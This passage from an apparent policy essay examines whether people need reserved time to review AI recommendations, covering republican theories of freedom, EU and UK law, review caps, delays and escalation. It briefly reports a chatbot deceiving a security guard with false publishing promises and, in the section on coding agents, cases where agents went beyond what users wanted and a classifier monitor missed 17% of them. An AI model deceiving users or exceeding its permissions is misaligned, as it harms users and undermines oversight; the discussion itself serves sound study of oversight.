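The caseworker's dependence on the job is a better basis for complaint. Lim (2017), in *Domination and the (Instrumental) Case for Free Time*, argues that employers dominate workers partly because vague employment contracts let employers fill in the details. Domination is also more severe when the worker would lose a lot by leaving. A caseworker whose manager can impose a ten-second limit and dismiss anyone who objects is in this position. But a rule on review times would limit only one of the manager's powers, and a union or protection against unfair dismissal might do more for the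 caseworker's freedom.

The tenant has a stronger claim because the payments are material resources, and losing them may mean losing a home. The manager would expose every tenant to a greater risk of mistaken refusal by cutting the review time. Pettit counts only knowing interference, but a manager who knows that more tenants will wrongly lose their payments can hardly call the effect accidental, even if the manager is not targeting anyone in particular.

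Giving the caseworker more time does not necessarily make the tenant freer. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination because an algorithm has no will of its own to impose, removes officials' discretion, and produces results that don't depend on an official's mood, hunger or pride. On this view, a caseworker with an hour per file has more opportunity to be arbitrary than one with ten seconds. Sparks and Jayaram add that people must be able to challenge the results, and that an algorithm can transmit its creators' will. Hamilton therefore regards their argument as compatible with his own warning that AI already dominates people.

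These arguments imply that accountability matters more to the tenant than the length of the first review. Lim lists three kinds of check on power: those who hold it must justify its use, those subject to it must be able to contest it, and abuses must have consequences. An official who answers to nobody would dominate the tenant even if they spent an hour on the decision. If the tenant can demand reasons and appeal before payments stop, a ten-second first decision may do little damage to their freedom.

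But the appeal works only if the person hearing it has time to judge it. Non-domination therefore requires decision time at some point in the process, though not always at the first approval. The tenant needs time too. As Lim points out, people who want to challenge a decision have to learn their rights, understand how someone has violated them and perhaps find legal help. A tenant with two jobs may not have time to do this, even with a formal right to appeal.

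### Seconds that nobody controls

In the grid case, the operator cannot take longer than 20 seconds, but no person is preventing them from doing so. Most political philosophers distinguish between being unable to do something and being unfree to do it. A climber trapped in a valley by an avalanche is unable to leave, whereas one locked behind a gate is unfree to leave. On this distinction, the 20-second limit is an unfortunate limit on the operator's ability rather than a loss of political freedom.

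An account based on autonomy leads to a less clear conclusion. The operator cannot consider how the cut would affect a dialysis patient in the district, so the decision is not fully their own. But if the operator helped to write the emergency plan and still agrees with it, carrying it out quickly may be autonomous. The residents might also accept the plan if they could debate beforehand which districts lose power and why.

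Short decision windows rarely have purely physical causes. Nobody chose how fast the fault spreads, but someone decided how much spare capacity to build and which district would lose power first. If a company made those choices without answering to anyone, Pettit could call that domination, even though nobody dominates the operator during the 20 seconds. Residents of a poorer district that always loses power first have a complaint about the plan rather than the operator's haste.

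Rosa's account fits cases where competition has shortened the time people have to decide. A trading firm cannot slow down alone without losing business, and perhaps no firm intended the resulting pace. This resembles what Lim, following Alex Gourevitch, calls structural domination, in which workers have to accept an employer's terms because they have no reasonable alternative to paid work, even if no particular employer set out to exploit them.

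The comparison is limited because Pettit requires an agent who could interfere, and a market has no will. But an exchange or a regulator can often slow everyone down at once. If it could do so but leaves the window short, it has chosen the pace, and people can demand reasons for that choice. The pure grid case applies only when nobody could reasonably lengthen the window.

### Ample time and a ranked list

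In the ranking case, the caseworker has plenty of time and all the options remain available, so Carter would find no loss of freedom. Pettit might find one, because he says that people can remove an option through agenda-setting and that manipulating someone's understanding of an option is a form of interference. A ranking that hides "reduce payments" on a second screen, or labels "stop payments" the standard choice when it isn't, could qualify. An honest ranking whose criteria anyone can inspect would not, and might help the caseworker.

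In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that a ranked list can weaken people's agency even when they have many options. Ji builds on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's idea of *opting*, which means facing a big, often irreversible decision as one's own, aware of the life one is giving up. Ullmann-Margalit contrasts opting with *converting*, in which someone is pushed into a new outlook, and *drifting*, in which someone moves into a future through inertia. Ji argues that AI systems can make drifting look like opting because the person still sees a list, picks something and doesn't feel forced.

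Ji is more concerned with the affected person than with the professional who uses the software. Suppose the benefit office gives the tenant a month to choose from a list of training courses, ranked by predicted earnings. The tenant may never ask why earnings should decide the order, or consider a course that the list leaves out. Ji uses the term *meta-capacity* for the ability to form, question and revise one's aims under uncertainty, and argues that it depends on institutions, role models and chances to experiment. People with little money are most at risk because they are least able to recover from a wrong choice.

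One of Ji's examples shows that more time can do little good by itself. A security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts, discussed them with a chatbot for months. It promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet the agent, but nobody came. He then printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office in Hangzhou. He had months to doubt the promises, but he seems to have lacked someone else to ask.

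Ji admits that this case is extreme, and it involves plain deception rather than ranking. The broader theory is harder to apply because teachers, parents and newspapers also make some futures seem more attractive than others. If all such influence weakened agency, hardly anyone would opt. Ji therefore needs a way to tell guidance from manipulation. One possible test is whether people can see the criteria, change the order and add their own option.

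The argument identifies something that neither non-interference nor a guaranteed hour can secure. It also fits the finding by Rastogi and colleagues that people decide less accurately when they see a wrong prediction, even with the same decision time. Ji requires AI systems to be honest about the limits of prediction, to fit their guidance to people's circumstances, and to acknowledge and repair the loss of alternatives when the guidance fails. But these three requirements do not include a minimum decision time.

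### Citizens and the pace of institutions

Citizens may have too few hours to take part in politics, or their institutions may have too few months to respond to a new system before it is in general use.

In *Time is Political* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Lisa Herzog argues that even people who only vote need time to inform themselves and discuss what they have learned. If robots and AI make a four-day week possible, she suggests, people could spend half of the extra free day on voluntary work with others. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI could make citizenship a substantial, skilled activity for many people by taking over productive labour. Athenian citizens had time for politics because slaves did much of the work. The paper does not predict that this will happen, because the surrounding institutions determine how people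 use freed time.

Hamilton focuses more on institutions. He argues that technology companies can influence elections through their algorithms, and that states struggle to hold them accountable, partly because the companies operate across borders and innovate quickly. This influence is domination in Pettit's sense if executives can use it at will. To govern themselves, citizens need time to understand what their representatives are banning, and a parliament that debates new systems promptly rather than three years after their release.

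Scheuerman's account seems to favour protecting the legislature's slower pace, but slowness can also prolong domination. If a parliament deliberates about benefit software for three years, tenants live under unregulated software all that time. What happens during deliberation matters more than how long it takes. If companies may release a system unless the law stops them, the public is on the loop, and every month of debate favours the company. If release requires approval, the public is in the loop, and delay burdens the company and anyone the system would have helped. A legislature that can suspend a system while it deliberates can work slowly without leaving people exposed to that system.

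### The case for a new condition of freedom

No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to argue directly that political freedom requires reserved decision time. *Latency and Human Agency* comes closest, but it defends an interval for judgement as part of agency. Holdo is concerned with political freedom but does not propose a guaranteed period. Lim proposes a guarantee, but for free time. An argument for reserved decision time as a new condition of freedom can be built from their ideas:

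1. A free person must be able to reflect on the options, and on how somebody arranged them, before acting.
2. Reflection takes time, and no other resource can fully replace it.
3. If someone else can take that time away at will, the person's ability to reflect depends on the other's goodwill.
4. A person who depends on another's goodwill in this way is not fully free.
5. Freedom therefore requires that a rule guarantee the time.

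Lim argues in the same way that free time has to be available as a matter of right, not at an employer's discretion.

However, the steps about goodwill apply Pettit's theory to time. They show that reserved time can protect against domination, which is already recognised as a loss of freedom. Reserved time would be a separate condition of freedom only if its absence explained a loss that existing accounts miss.

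A separate condition for decision time doesn't improve the analysis in any of the three cases. In the manager case, non-domination already explains what is wrong. In the grid case, the condition would imply that the operator is unfree because electricity moves quickly, which seems to confuse freedom with ability. In the ranking case, a rule could satisfy the condition by guaranteeing the caseworker's hour, yet this case has the most serious problem according to the accounts of autonomy and deliberative freedom.

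Defenders could reply that the new condition requires time as well as good information and fairly presented options. This would answer the ranking case, but only by adding the requirements of autonomy. They could also exempt physical limits, as the word "political" suggests they should. The condition would then apply only when a person or institution controls the time, so it would again come close to non-domination.

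Two alternatives give time a more modest role. Rose treats it as a resource, like money or education, for exercising freedoms people already have. For Lim, it also helps people resist domination. If time is only a resource, an office could reasonably give the caseworker less of it and spend the savings on clearer files or legal help for tenants. The case for a rule protecting that time is stronger if it also protects against domination, because it then matters who can take it away.

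Rose describes Lim's republican argument for free time as indirect and contingent, because it works only if guaranteeing specifically political time is not viable. An argument for reserved decision time similarly depends on the alternatives. If an independent appeal would protect tenants better than ten guaranteed minutes for the caseworker, anyone concerned with the tenants' freedom should prefer the appeal. *Taking it home with you* extends Lim's kind of reasoning to the boundary between work and home, and argues that protecting non-work time would reduce employers' domination of workers.

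Time could become more important under Pettit's theory, because he says that the basic liberties can vary with technology and culture. If software proposed most decisions about housing, credit and work, people might be unable to live securely without access to someone who had time to reconsider their case. Citizens could then write that access into law as one of the protections that free status requires. Its purpose would still be to protect people from domination, so it would not be a new kind of freedom.

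Step 4 is therefore too broad. Short decision time alone does not make a caseworker less free in the political sense, although they may be less free if a superior has unchecked control over that time and they cannot easily leave the job. The tenant is less free if nobody with enough time ever has to answer for the decision. Citizens are less free when systems that affect them spread faster than their institutions can question or stop those systems.

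### Imposed delay

A rule that makes people wait can itself restrict freedom. Many American states have required women to wait between receiving information about abortion and having one. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait, and the controlling opinion accepted that a period of reflection could make an important decision more informed. Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed because he thought the wait rested on unacceptable assumptions about women's ability to decide, and that many had already reflected before coming to the clinic. The trial court had found that the wait often lasted much longer than a day because it required two visits, and that this burden fell most heavily on poor women who had to travel far. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, but these objections apply to other compulsory waits.

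If freedom means non-interference, a law that imposes a waiting period restricts it by removing the option of acting today. The law may also fail to support autonomy, because a person who has already decided gains nothing from another day, and the legislature has judged that their own reflection wasn't enough. Pettit would also ask whether the people subject to the law share equally in controlling it.

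A wait that someone has chosen is different from one imposed on them. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who may be grateful to whoever locks the drinks cupboard. Someone who asks a bank to hold any large transfer for a day has likewise used their freedom to arrange a delay. The bank would need a much better reason to impose the same delay on every customer.

Designers of AI systems face a version of this objection. *Reflective Computing* (2026) argues that people should have the final say over the pace of an interaction, including whether to slow it down, speed it up or decline an invitation. In 51 (38%) of the systems it reviews, the system or its designer initiates and times nearly every interaction, and in 34 the user has no meaningful control over the pace. The paper puts AI decision aids that impose pauses in the same category, including the "cognitive forcing" designs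 that Buçinca and colleagues tested. Systems that let users set the pace averaged 5.7 on the paper's other criteria, compared with 3.8 for those that set the pace themselves. These scores rate the designs, so they do not show that users who controlled the pace made better decisions.

*Losing Our Minds*, a magazine commentary in The Humanist, recommends both required and optional pauses. Teams would count out 120 seconds before adopting an important recommendation from an AI model, and each participant would have a red card to call a brief pause. The 120-second wait applies even to someone who has already checked the recommendation, while the red card lets people who need more time decide when to pause.

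Reserved time is closer to the red card, because a caseworker who is given ten minutes may still answer after two. The objection to imposed delay therefore does not apply directly to it.

The distinction is hard to maintain at work, though. A manager who cannot shorten the window could still reward staff for answering early, and soon nobody would dare to use the full ten minutes. Laws on maximum working hours raise the same difficulty, since a limit that employees can waive protects them poorly if employers can pressure them to do so. A regulator might therefore have to impose a minimum delay to make the guarantee effective.

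Lim objects to compulsory political time. If the state set aside five hours a week for civic activity, she argues, it would have to monitor citizens to make sure they used the time properly, which would increase its power over them. An employer who had to prove that caseworkers spent their ten minutes thinking might similarly track their eyes and keystrokes. Requiring only a minimum delay is less intrusive, but it cannot ensure that caseworkers use the time to think.

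A delay is easier to justify when it is imposed on a caseworker than on a woman seeking an abortion. The caseworker is using a public power over someone else, and rules already govern how officials use such powers, whereas the woman is making a decision about her own body. But delaying an official can still restrict the person affected by the decision. If the program recommends restoring a tenant's payments, a compulsory ten-minute review does the tenant almost no harm, but if the review can take ten days, the tenant may lose their home.

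## Rules and designs that reserve time

According to step 5 of the argument, a rule or a design should guarantee decision time. The main EU and UK laws on automated decisions require a human reviewer, or give people extra rights if there isn't one, but they do not set a minimum time for the review.

### What the law requires

| Rule | Operative words | Time for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Not mentioned |
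| EU AI Act, Article 14 | able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" | Implied |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" | Implied at most |
| EU platform work directive, Article 10 | "sufficient human resources" | Implied |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "no meaningful human involvement" | Implied |

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that another law permits. The article does not apply if a person makes the decision, and it does not specify how carefully that person must work. European regulators' guidelines partly address this by stating that an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement".

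In the SCHUFA case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a woman who wanted a loan, and the lender refused her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The judgment sets no time-based test, but a short review could be evidence that the lender drew strongly on the score, because a loan officer with five seconds can do little else. A long review would not prove the opposite, since someone can spend an hour on a file and still defer to the score.

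The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use for recruitment or public bodies use to decide on benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that human overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, reject it and stop the system. People can't interpret output without enough time, so the article implies that R ≥ J. But the article mainly binds the developer, who does not control how many cases a reviewer gets.

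Article 26 binds the organisation that uses the system and lists the reviewer's competence, training, authority and support. An inspector can check most of these from documents. The list omits time, which depends on the workload. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

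The platform work directive covers companies that assign work through an app, such as food delivery services. EU countries had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive also protects the overseers from dismissal or discipline for overriding the system. Extra time would not remove the threat of discipline, which UnitedHealth staff faced if they departed from the software's projection. A worker who asks for a review must get an answer within two weeks, but the directive does not guarantee the reviewer a minimum amount of time.

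### The UK rules and the recruitment findings

In the UK, Parliament replaced Article 22 with new provisions that define a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Since 5 February 2026, an organisation that makes a significant decision of this kind has had to tell the affected person about it, let them put their case and challenge the result, and have a human step in if they ask. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that these safeguards do not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced it.

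An organisation therefore has a reason to describe its reviews as meaningful. If a reviewer does just enough to count as involved, the affected person loses the right to these safeguards and may get little in return.

Huq's article is about another rule, the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 case. It requires public officials to take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before deciding. The duty implies some decision time, because an official with ten seconds cannot make many inquiries. But courts usually let the official judge how much inquiry is enough, and intervene only if that judgement was unreasonable.

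The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates themselves. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's 2026 findings, concluded that many decisions were in practice solely automated. In one case study, the tool labels each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts these rejections as automated decisions.

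Two applicants for the same job can get very different amounts of a manager's time, and the software's score determines who gets less. The ICO linked the problem to high volumes of applications, but it set no minimum time per candidate. It told employers to ensure meaningful human involvement for every candidate or apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

The ICO also said that helping to design the scoring does not make people meaningfully involved, because that work was done long before anyone applied. UK law on these decisions therefore does not accept prior control as a substitute for a human decision about the particular candidate. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (March 2026), also addresses meaningful involvement. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the draft requires the reviewer to act before the decision takes effect, be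 able to change it, understand the system, and take the relevant data into account. Occasional spot checks are not enough. These conditions imply that the reviewer needs time, but they do not include an explicit requirement for it.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in a report of 14 September 2026 that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output, which again implies decision time without mentioning it. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have the practical power to act on that view "within the time available".

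*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, also calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. The government had two months to respond but made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### Guidance that mentions time

Two European regulators have directly addressed the time reviewers need. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) advises organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review", with the amount depending on the judgement involved. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows an offence. In this report's terms, J differs between the two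 tasks even though the photograph is the same.

The Dutch data protection authority's (AP) consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) similarly states that human intervention becomes less meaningful as the reviewer's time gets shorter, and that there is "no ideal time unit" because so much depends on the context. It warns about targets for the number of decisions per day. It also suggests questions for organisations to ask themselves, including how long reviewers usually have, how this relates to the kind of decision, and whether there is a daily minimum number of cases.

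Answering the questions would quickly reveal a situation like Cigna's, but neither document creates a duty, so an employer could answer every question honestly and change nothing. The EDPS says it is not offering a legal interpretation, and the AP describes its draft as a tool rather than a checklist.

### Minimum delays

A minimum delay stops a person from giving a decision until a set time has passed. Under French law, a borrower cannot accept a home loan offer until ten days after receiving it, so a salesperson gains nothing by pressing for an immediate signature.

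A fixed delay, like the 120 seconds that the commentary in The Humanist recommends, is easy to enforce but can't suit every case. Two minutes is too short for the strike in the thought experiment, which takes four minutes to judge, and needlessly long for a file with an obvious mistake in its first line. The total time spent waiting also depends on volume. A team that adopts three important recommendations a day would wait six minutes. If an office applied the delay to 2,400 cases a day, reviewers would wait 80 hours, nearly three times the 28 hours that the four reviewers in the earlier illustration work in total.

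Those reviewers would probably open several cases at once and let the countdowns run together. The log would then show two minutes per case, although each case might get ten seconds of attention. Reviewers can also wait out a delay without thinking about the case, and the experiments on enforced waiting gave mixed results.

A rule can also delay only the doubtful cases. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Previously, a payment normally had to arrive by the end of the next business day. The change gives banks more time to investigate suspicious payments, but it relies on them to pick the right ones. If a bank holds the payment for a house by mistake, the customer may lose the house.

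### Caps on cases per reviewer

A cap limits how many cases one person may review in a given period. American laboratories that check smear tests for signs of cancer have worked under one for decades. In the 1980s, some paid technicians by the slide, and newspapers reported that rushed technicians had missed cancers. A federal rule now limits each technician to 100 slides in 24 hours and requires them to spend at least eight hours on that many, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide.

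Several provisions are meant to keep employers from getting around the rule. The limit applies across all of a technician's workplaces, so taking a second job does not raise it. A supervisor must set an individual limit for each technician and reassess it at least every six months. Laboratories also may not use the maximum of 100 as a performance target, because they can easily come to expect technicians to reach it.

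Some later systems use software to scan each slide and select the areas where abnormal cells are most likely, so that the technician can look at those areas alone. American regulators count a slide reviewed this way as half a slide, which raises the maximum to 200 a day and cuts the average time per slide to 2.4 minutes. This assumes that checking the selected areas takes half as long as checking the whole slide. If it takes longer, the cap leaves too little time, as the four-second estimate did for the Boeing 737 MAX.

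The main drawback of a cap is that it requires more staff. If the office with 2,400 cases a day limited each reviewer to 100, it would need 24 reviewers instead of four. If it kept only four, most cases would wait, and the queue would grow every day. A cap also counts every case equally, so a reviewer with an unusually difficult batch may still run out of time.

### The army's planning rule

The United States Army's field manual on planning protects subordinates' time by telling commanders to use no more than one-third of the available time for their own planning and to leave the rest to the units below them. Suppose a battalion receives an order twelve hours before an operation. Its staff should issue their own order within four hours, which leaves the companies eight. If each company uses a third of that, its platoons get five hours and twenty minutes. If the battalion staff instead spent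 nine hours perfecting the plan, the companies would get three hours and the platoons two.

The military's one-third/two-thirds rule, which leaves subordinates two-thirds of the available planning time, comes close to reserving time because it restricts the superior, whose delay would otherwise reduce everyone else's time. The superior's plan is less polished as a result. The rule is only a guide, and a commander who ignores it may face no penalty if the operation goes well. It also sets aside a share of the time rather than a fixed amount, so subordinates would get only 20 seconds if 30 were available.

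Designers could apply the same idea to software. If an insurer has three days to answer a request for treatment, designers could make its system produce a recommendation on the first day. The doctor would then have two days to review it, rather than an hour before the deadline. This would lengthen W without delaying the patient's answer, although the system might have less information.

### No action at expiry

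A rule can also specify what happens if nobody answers in time. In England and Wales, police can normally hold a suspect for 24 hours without charge. When the time runs out, they must charge the suspect, release them or obtain an extension.

This default makes the police force bear the consequences of a shortage of time, although it gives the decider no extra time. The force has a reason to employ enough reviewers because the suspect goes free if nobody reviews the detention in time. If detention continued until somebody reviewed it, a force with too few reviewers would lose nothing. An insurer would have a similar incentive if a claim became payable whenever no doctor had reviewed its proposed refusal within a week.

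When unapproved recommendations lapse by default, correct ones lapse too, so the police release some suspects they had good reason to hold. The default can also make rushed approvals more likely. For example, an insurer with a thousand refusals about to expire might order its doctors to sign them all on the last afternoon. The rule therefore works best with a cap or some other check on how people approve recommendations.

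### Second reviewers and escalation

When a second reviewer is required, a recommendation takes effect only if two people agree. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 of the AI Act prohibits acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate, so the requirement may not apply where a false match does the most harm.

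The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes principle". In the sequential version, the second person checks the first person's decision. In the parallel version, the two decide without knowing each other's answer, so neither influences the other. Suppose each person independently accepts 95% of correct recommendations and rejects half of the wrong ones. If an action requires both approvals, the pair rejects three-quarters of the wrong recommendations but accepts only about 90% of the correct ones. Using two people also takes twice as much staff time.

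The calculation assumes that the two people make different mistakes. If both see the same misleading score, they may both accept it. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reported that two-person crews in a flight simulation were about as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Each person may also work faster because the other is there to catch mistakes. An employer who adds a second reviewer without adding staff hours gives each reviewer half as much time per case.

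Escalation passes difficult cases to someone with more time or authority. Police detention rules use it for serious offences. A superintendent can extend the 24-hour limit to 36 hours, and a magistrates' court can extend it to 96. Most cases never reach the court, so the court spends its time on the few that need it. The EDPS similarly recommends that software assessing benefit claims alert a person and hand over the case if a claimant's income records conflict.

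Escalation fails if nobody recognises that a case is difficult. In Tempe, Uber's car kept misclassifying the pedestrian and alerted its operator too late. People may also avoid escalating or overruling a case because doing so causes trouble. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could change the category, but they had excessive workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors, according to the EDPS. A busy adviser who disagreed with the software would lose time and goodwill.

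### Reconsidering afterwards

A right to reconsideration lets the first decision take effect quickly and reserves time for the cases that people challenge. The platform work directive's two-week review is one example. Reconsideration takes less reviewer time than a slow first review of every case, and it lets the affected person supply facts that the first reviewer never saw.

But the right only helps people who use it. KFF, an American health research organisation, studied requests for advance approval under Medicare Advantage, a private insurance programme mainly for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals in 2023, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals they appealed against. People presumably appeal when they have a good case, so the refusals nobody appealed against were probably wrong less often, but some of those patients would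 probably have won.

Organisations can look for such errors themselves by reviewing a sample of decisions. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. But it cautions that harm may occur before the review, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample get no individual review. Sampling can improve the system, but it cannot remedy a bombing or any other irreversible action.

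### Approving AI agents' actions

Programming agents have made repeated approval part of many people's working day. These agents write and run software on the user's computer, and by default they may ask for permission before changing a file or running a command. The agent waits until the user answers, so a request can stay open for hours. The pressure to answer quickly comes from the number of requests and the user's wish to get on with the work.

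Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving individual actions (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop).

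The 93% figure does not show that users approve requests without thinking. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the user refuses 70. The user might have refused all ten harmful requests and 60 harmless ones, or 70 harmless ones and no harmful ones. The approval rate is 93% in both cases. To tell them apart, a developer would need r, the share of wrong recommendations that people reject. None of these figures measures r or how long users spent on each request.

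Anthropic has responded by using prior control to reduce the number of approvals its agent requests. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that restricts the files and network connections the agent can reach, and reports that it cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. For someone with half an hour a day for approvals, a fall from 100 requests to 16 raises the time available for each from 18 seconds to almost two minutes.

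The auto mode goes further and replaces most of the user's approvals with a second AI model, which blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. When Anthropic tested this model on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the model missed 17%. A user who approves everything would miss all 52, while a careful user might do better than the model. Nobody can determine which check is safer for a particular user without measuring r.

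Airport security has a method for measuring r called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and immediately tells screeners whether they found them. The EDPS recommends such tests to keep reviewers attentive. The tests also provide feedback, which people who approve recommendations usually lack. Developers could similarly insert a harmful-looking request that the agent would never carry out. However, each test takes some of the reviewer's time, and reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones, as may have happened in the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues.

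### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that no human takes part in, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. He raises two objections:

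1. *People cannot do what the policies expect.* Research finds that they often fail to notice an algorithm's errors and override it when it is right. The policies assume an ability that their authors have not tested.

2. *The policies therefore legitimise bad systems.* An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the human reviewer as the safeguard. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the reviewer.

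The second objection would also apply to reserved time. A guarantee that a trained caseworker spends ten minutes on every case sounds reassuring, even if the caseworker couldn't detect the software's errors in an hour. An agency could use the guarantee to defend software that it should never have bought. The AP's draft similarly warns that the many questions about human intervention can distract an organisation from asking whether the decision is unethical in the first place.

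Green wants institutions rather than individual reviewers to provide the main check. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not use the algorithm without public approval. For example, a benefits office would have to test whether its caseworkers catch the program's mistakes at their normal workload. If they caught hardly any, the office could not count them as a safeguard.

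One reply is that reviewers do more than correct errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof et al., 2023), which Crick cites, distinguishes several roles, such as justifying decisions, being accountable for them and slowing the process down. A caseworker who finds few mistakes may still be able to explain a decision to a tenant. This is a good reason to keep the caseworker, but only if the agency states which role the caseworker is meant to fill. An agency that advertises error correction but provides only explanations has misled the public in the way Green describes. And a caseworker who is there to be accountable but lacks control is a moral crumple zone, blamed for outcomes they could not prevent.

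The evidence about people's abilities is also more mixed than the first objection suggests. In some experiments, people rejected wrong advice more often when they had more time or a better design. But these improvements depended on the task, which supports Green's demand that each agency test its own arrangement instead of relying on a general rule.

A more serious difficulty is that institutions approve a system before anyone knows the individual cases. This prior control cannot account for a tenant whose circumstances the planners never imagined. The public may also approve harsh software if the people it affects are few or unpopular. Green's institutions could therefore decide whether a system is acceptable and whether its reviewers need ten minutes or an hour, but somebody would still have to consider the unusual cases.

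Institutions are not always more reliable than individuals, and they can cause individual checks to fail, as happened in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax records against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices. The EDPS reports that managers set targets that rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy, and that many employees processed notices without a proper review.

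Johann Laux's proposals for "institutionalised distrust", which the EDPS summarises, address this problem. They include limited terms for overseers, collective decisions, published tests of how well oversight works, and the right to challenge both the system and its overseers in court. A guarantee of decision time would fit among these safeguards if outsiders could check it by seeing the workload and the results of tests with planted errors, because the organisation that benefits from fast approvals should not be the only judge of whether ten minutes is enough.

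### When delay harms the affected person

All of these designs assume that the affected person benefits from a slower decision, but a patient who needs urgent treatment does not. In *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (2017), Christopher Seymour and colleagues studied 49,331 New York hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each additional hour before staff completed the first set of treatments was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital.

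Suppose software warns that a patient has sepsis, and a rule requires ten minutes of review before treatment. If the trend holds for such short delays, the review would raise the odds of death by about 0.7%. About 23% of the patients in the study died, so that is roughly one more death for every 1,000 sepsis patients. The study cannot prove that the delay caused the deaths, since patients who got faster treatment may have differed in other ways. The review would still have to prevent enough harm from false alarms to justify that risk. A single dose of antibiotics does most patients little harm, so a hospital could reasonably start treatment at once and use the ten minutes to decide whether to continue.

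Food assistance offices in the United States normally have 30 days to decide on an application, but must help households in urgent need within seven days. To meet this deadline, they can confirm the applicant's identity and postpone most other checks until after the first payment. Some people therefore receive money they were not entitled to. Recovering money can also cause hardship, as it did when the Australian government's Robodebt scheme pursued people for debts, many of which they did not owe.

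Stopping a benefit is different because the affected person gains from the delay. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments, since people without other income might have nothing to live on while they appealed. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. It weighed three things:

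- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a mistake, and how far an additional procedure would reduce it
- the cost to the government

The court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, so recipients were less likely to be destitute while they waited. Yet the wait for a final decision after a hearing could exceed a year, and critics can fairly object that many disabled people have no other income either.

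The court's second question is the most useful for deciding whether to reserve time. Giving a caseworker ten more minutes with a file helps little if nothing in it would reveal a mistake, whereas a two-minute telephone call to the tenant might reveal one. Whether to reserve time also depends on what the software recommends. A benefits office could let recommendations to start or restore payments take effect immediately, but require a review before acting on a recommendation to stop them.

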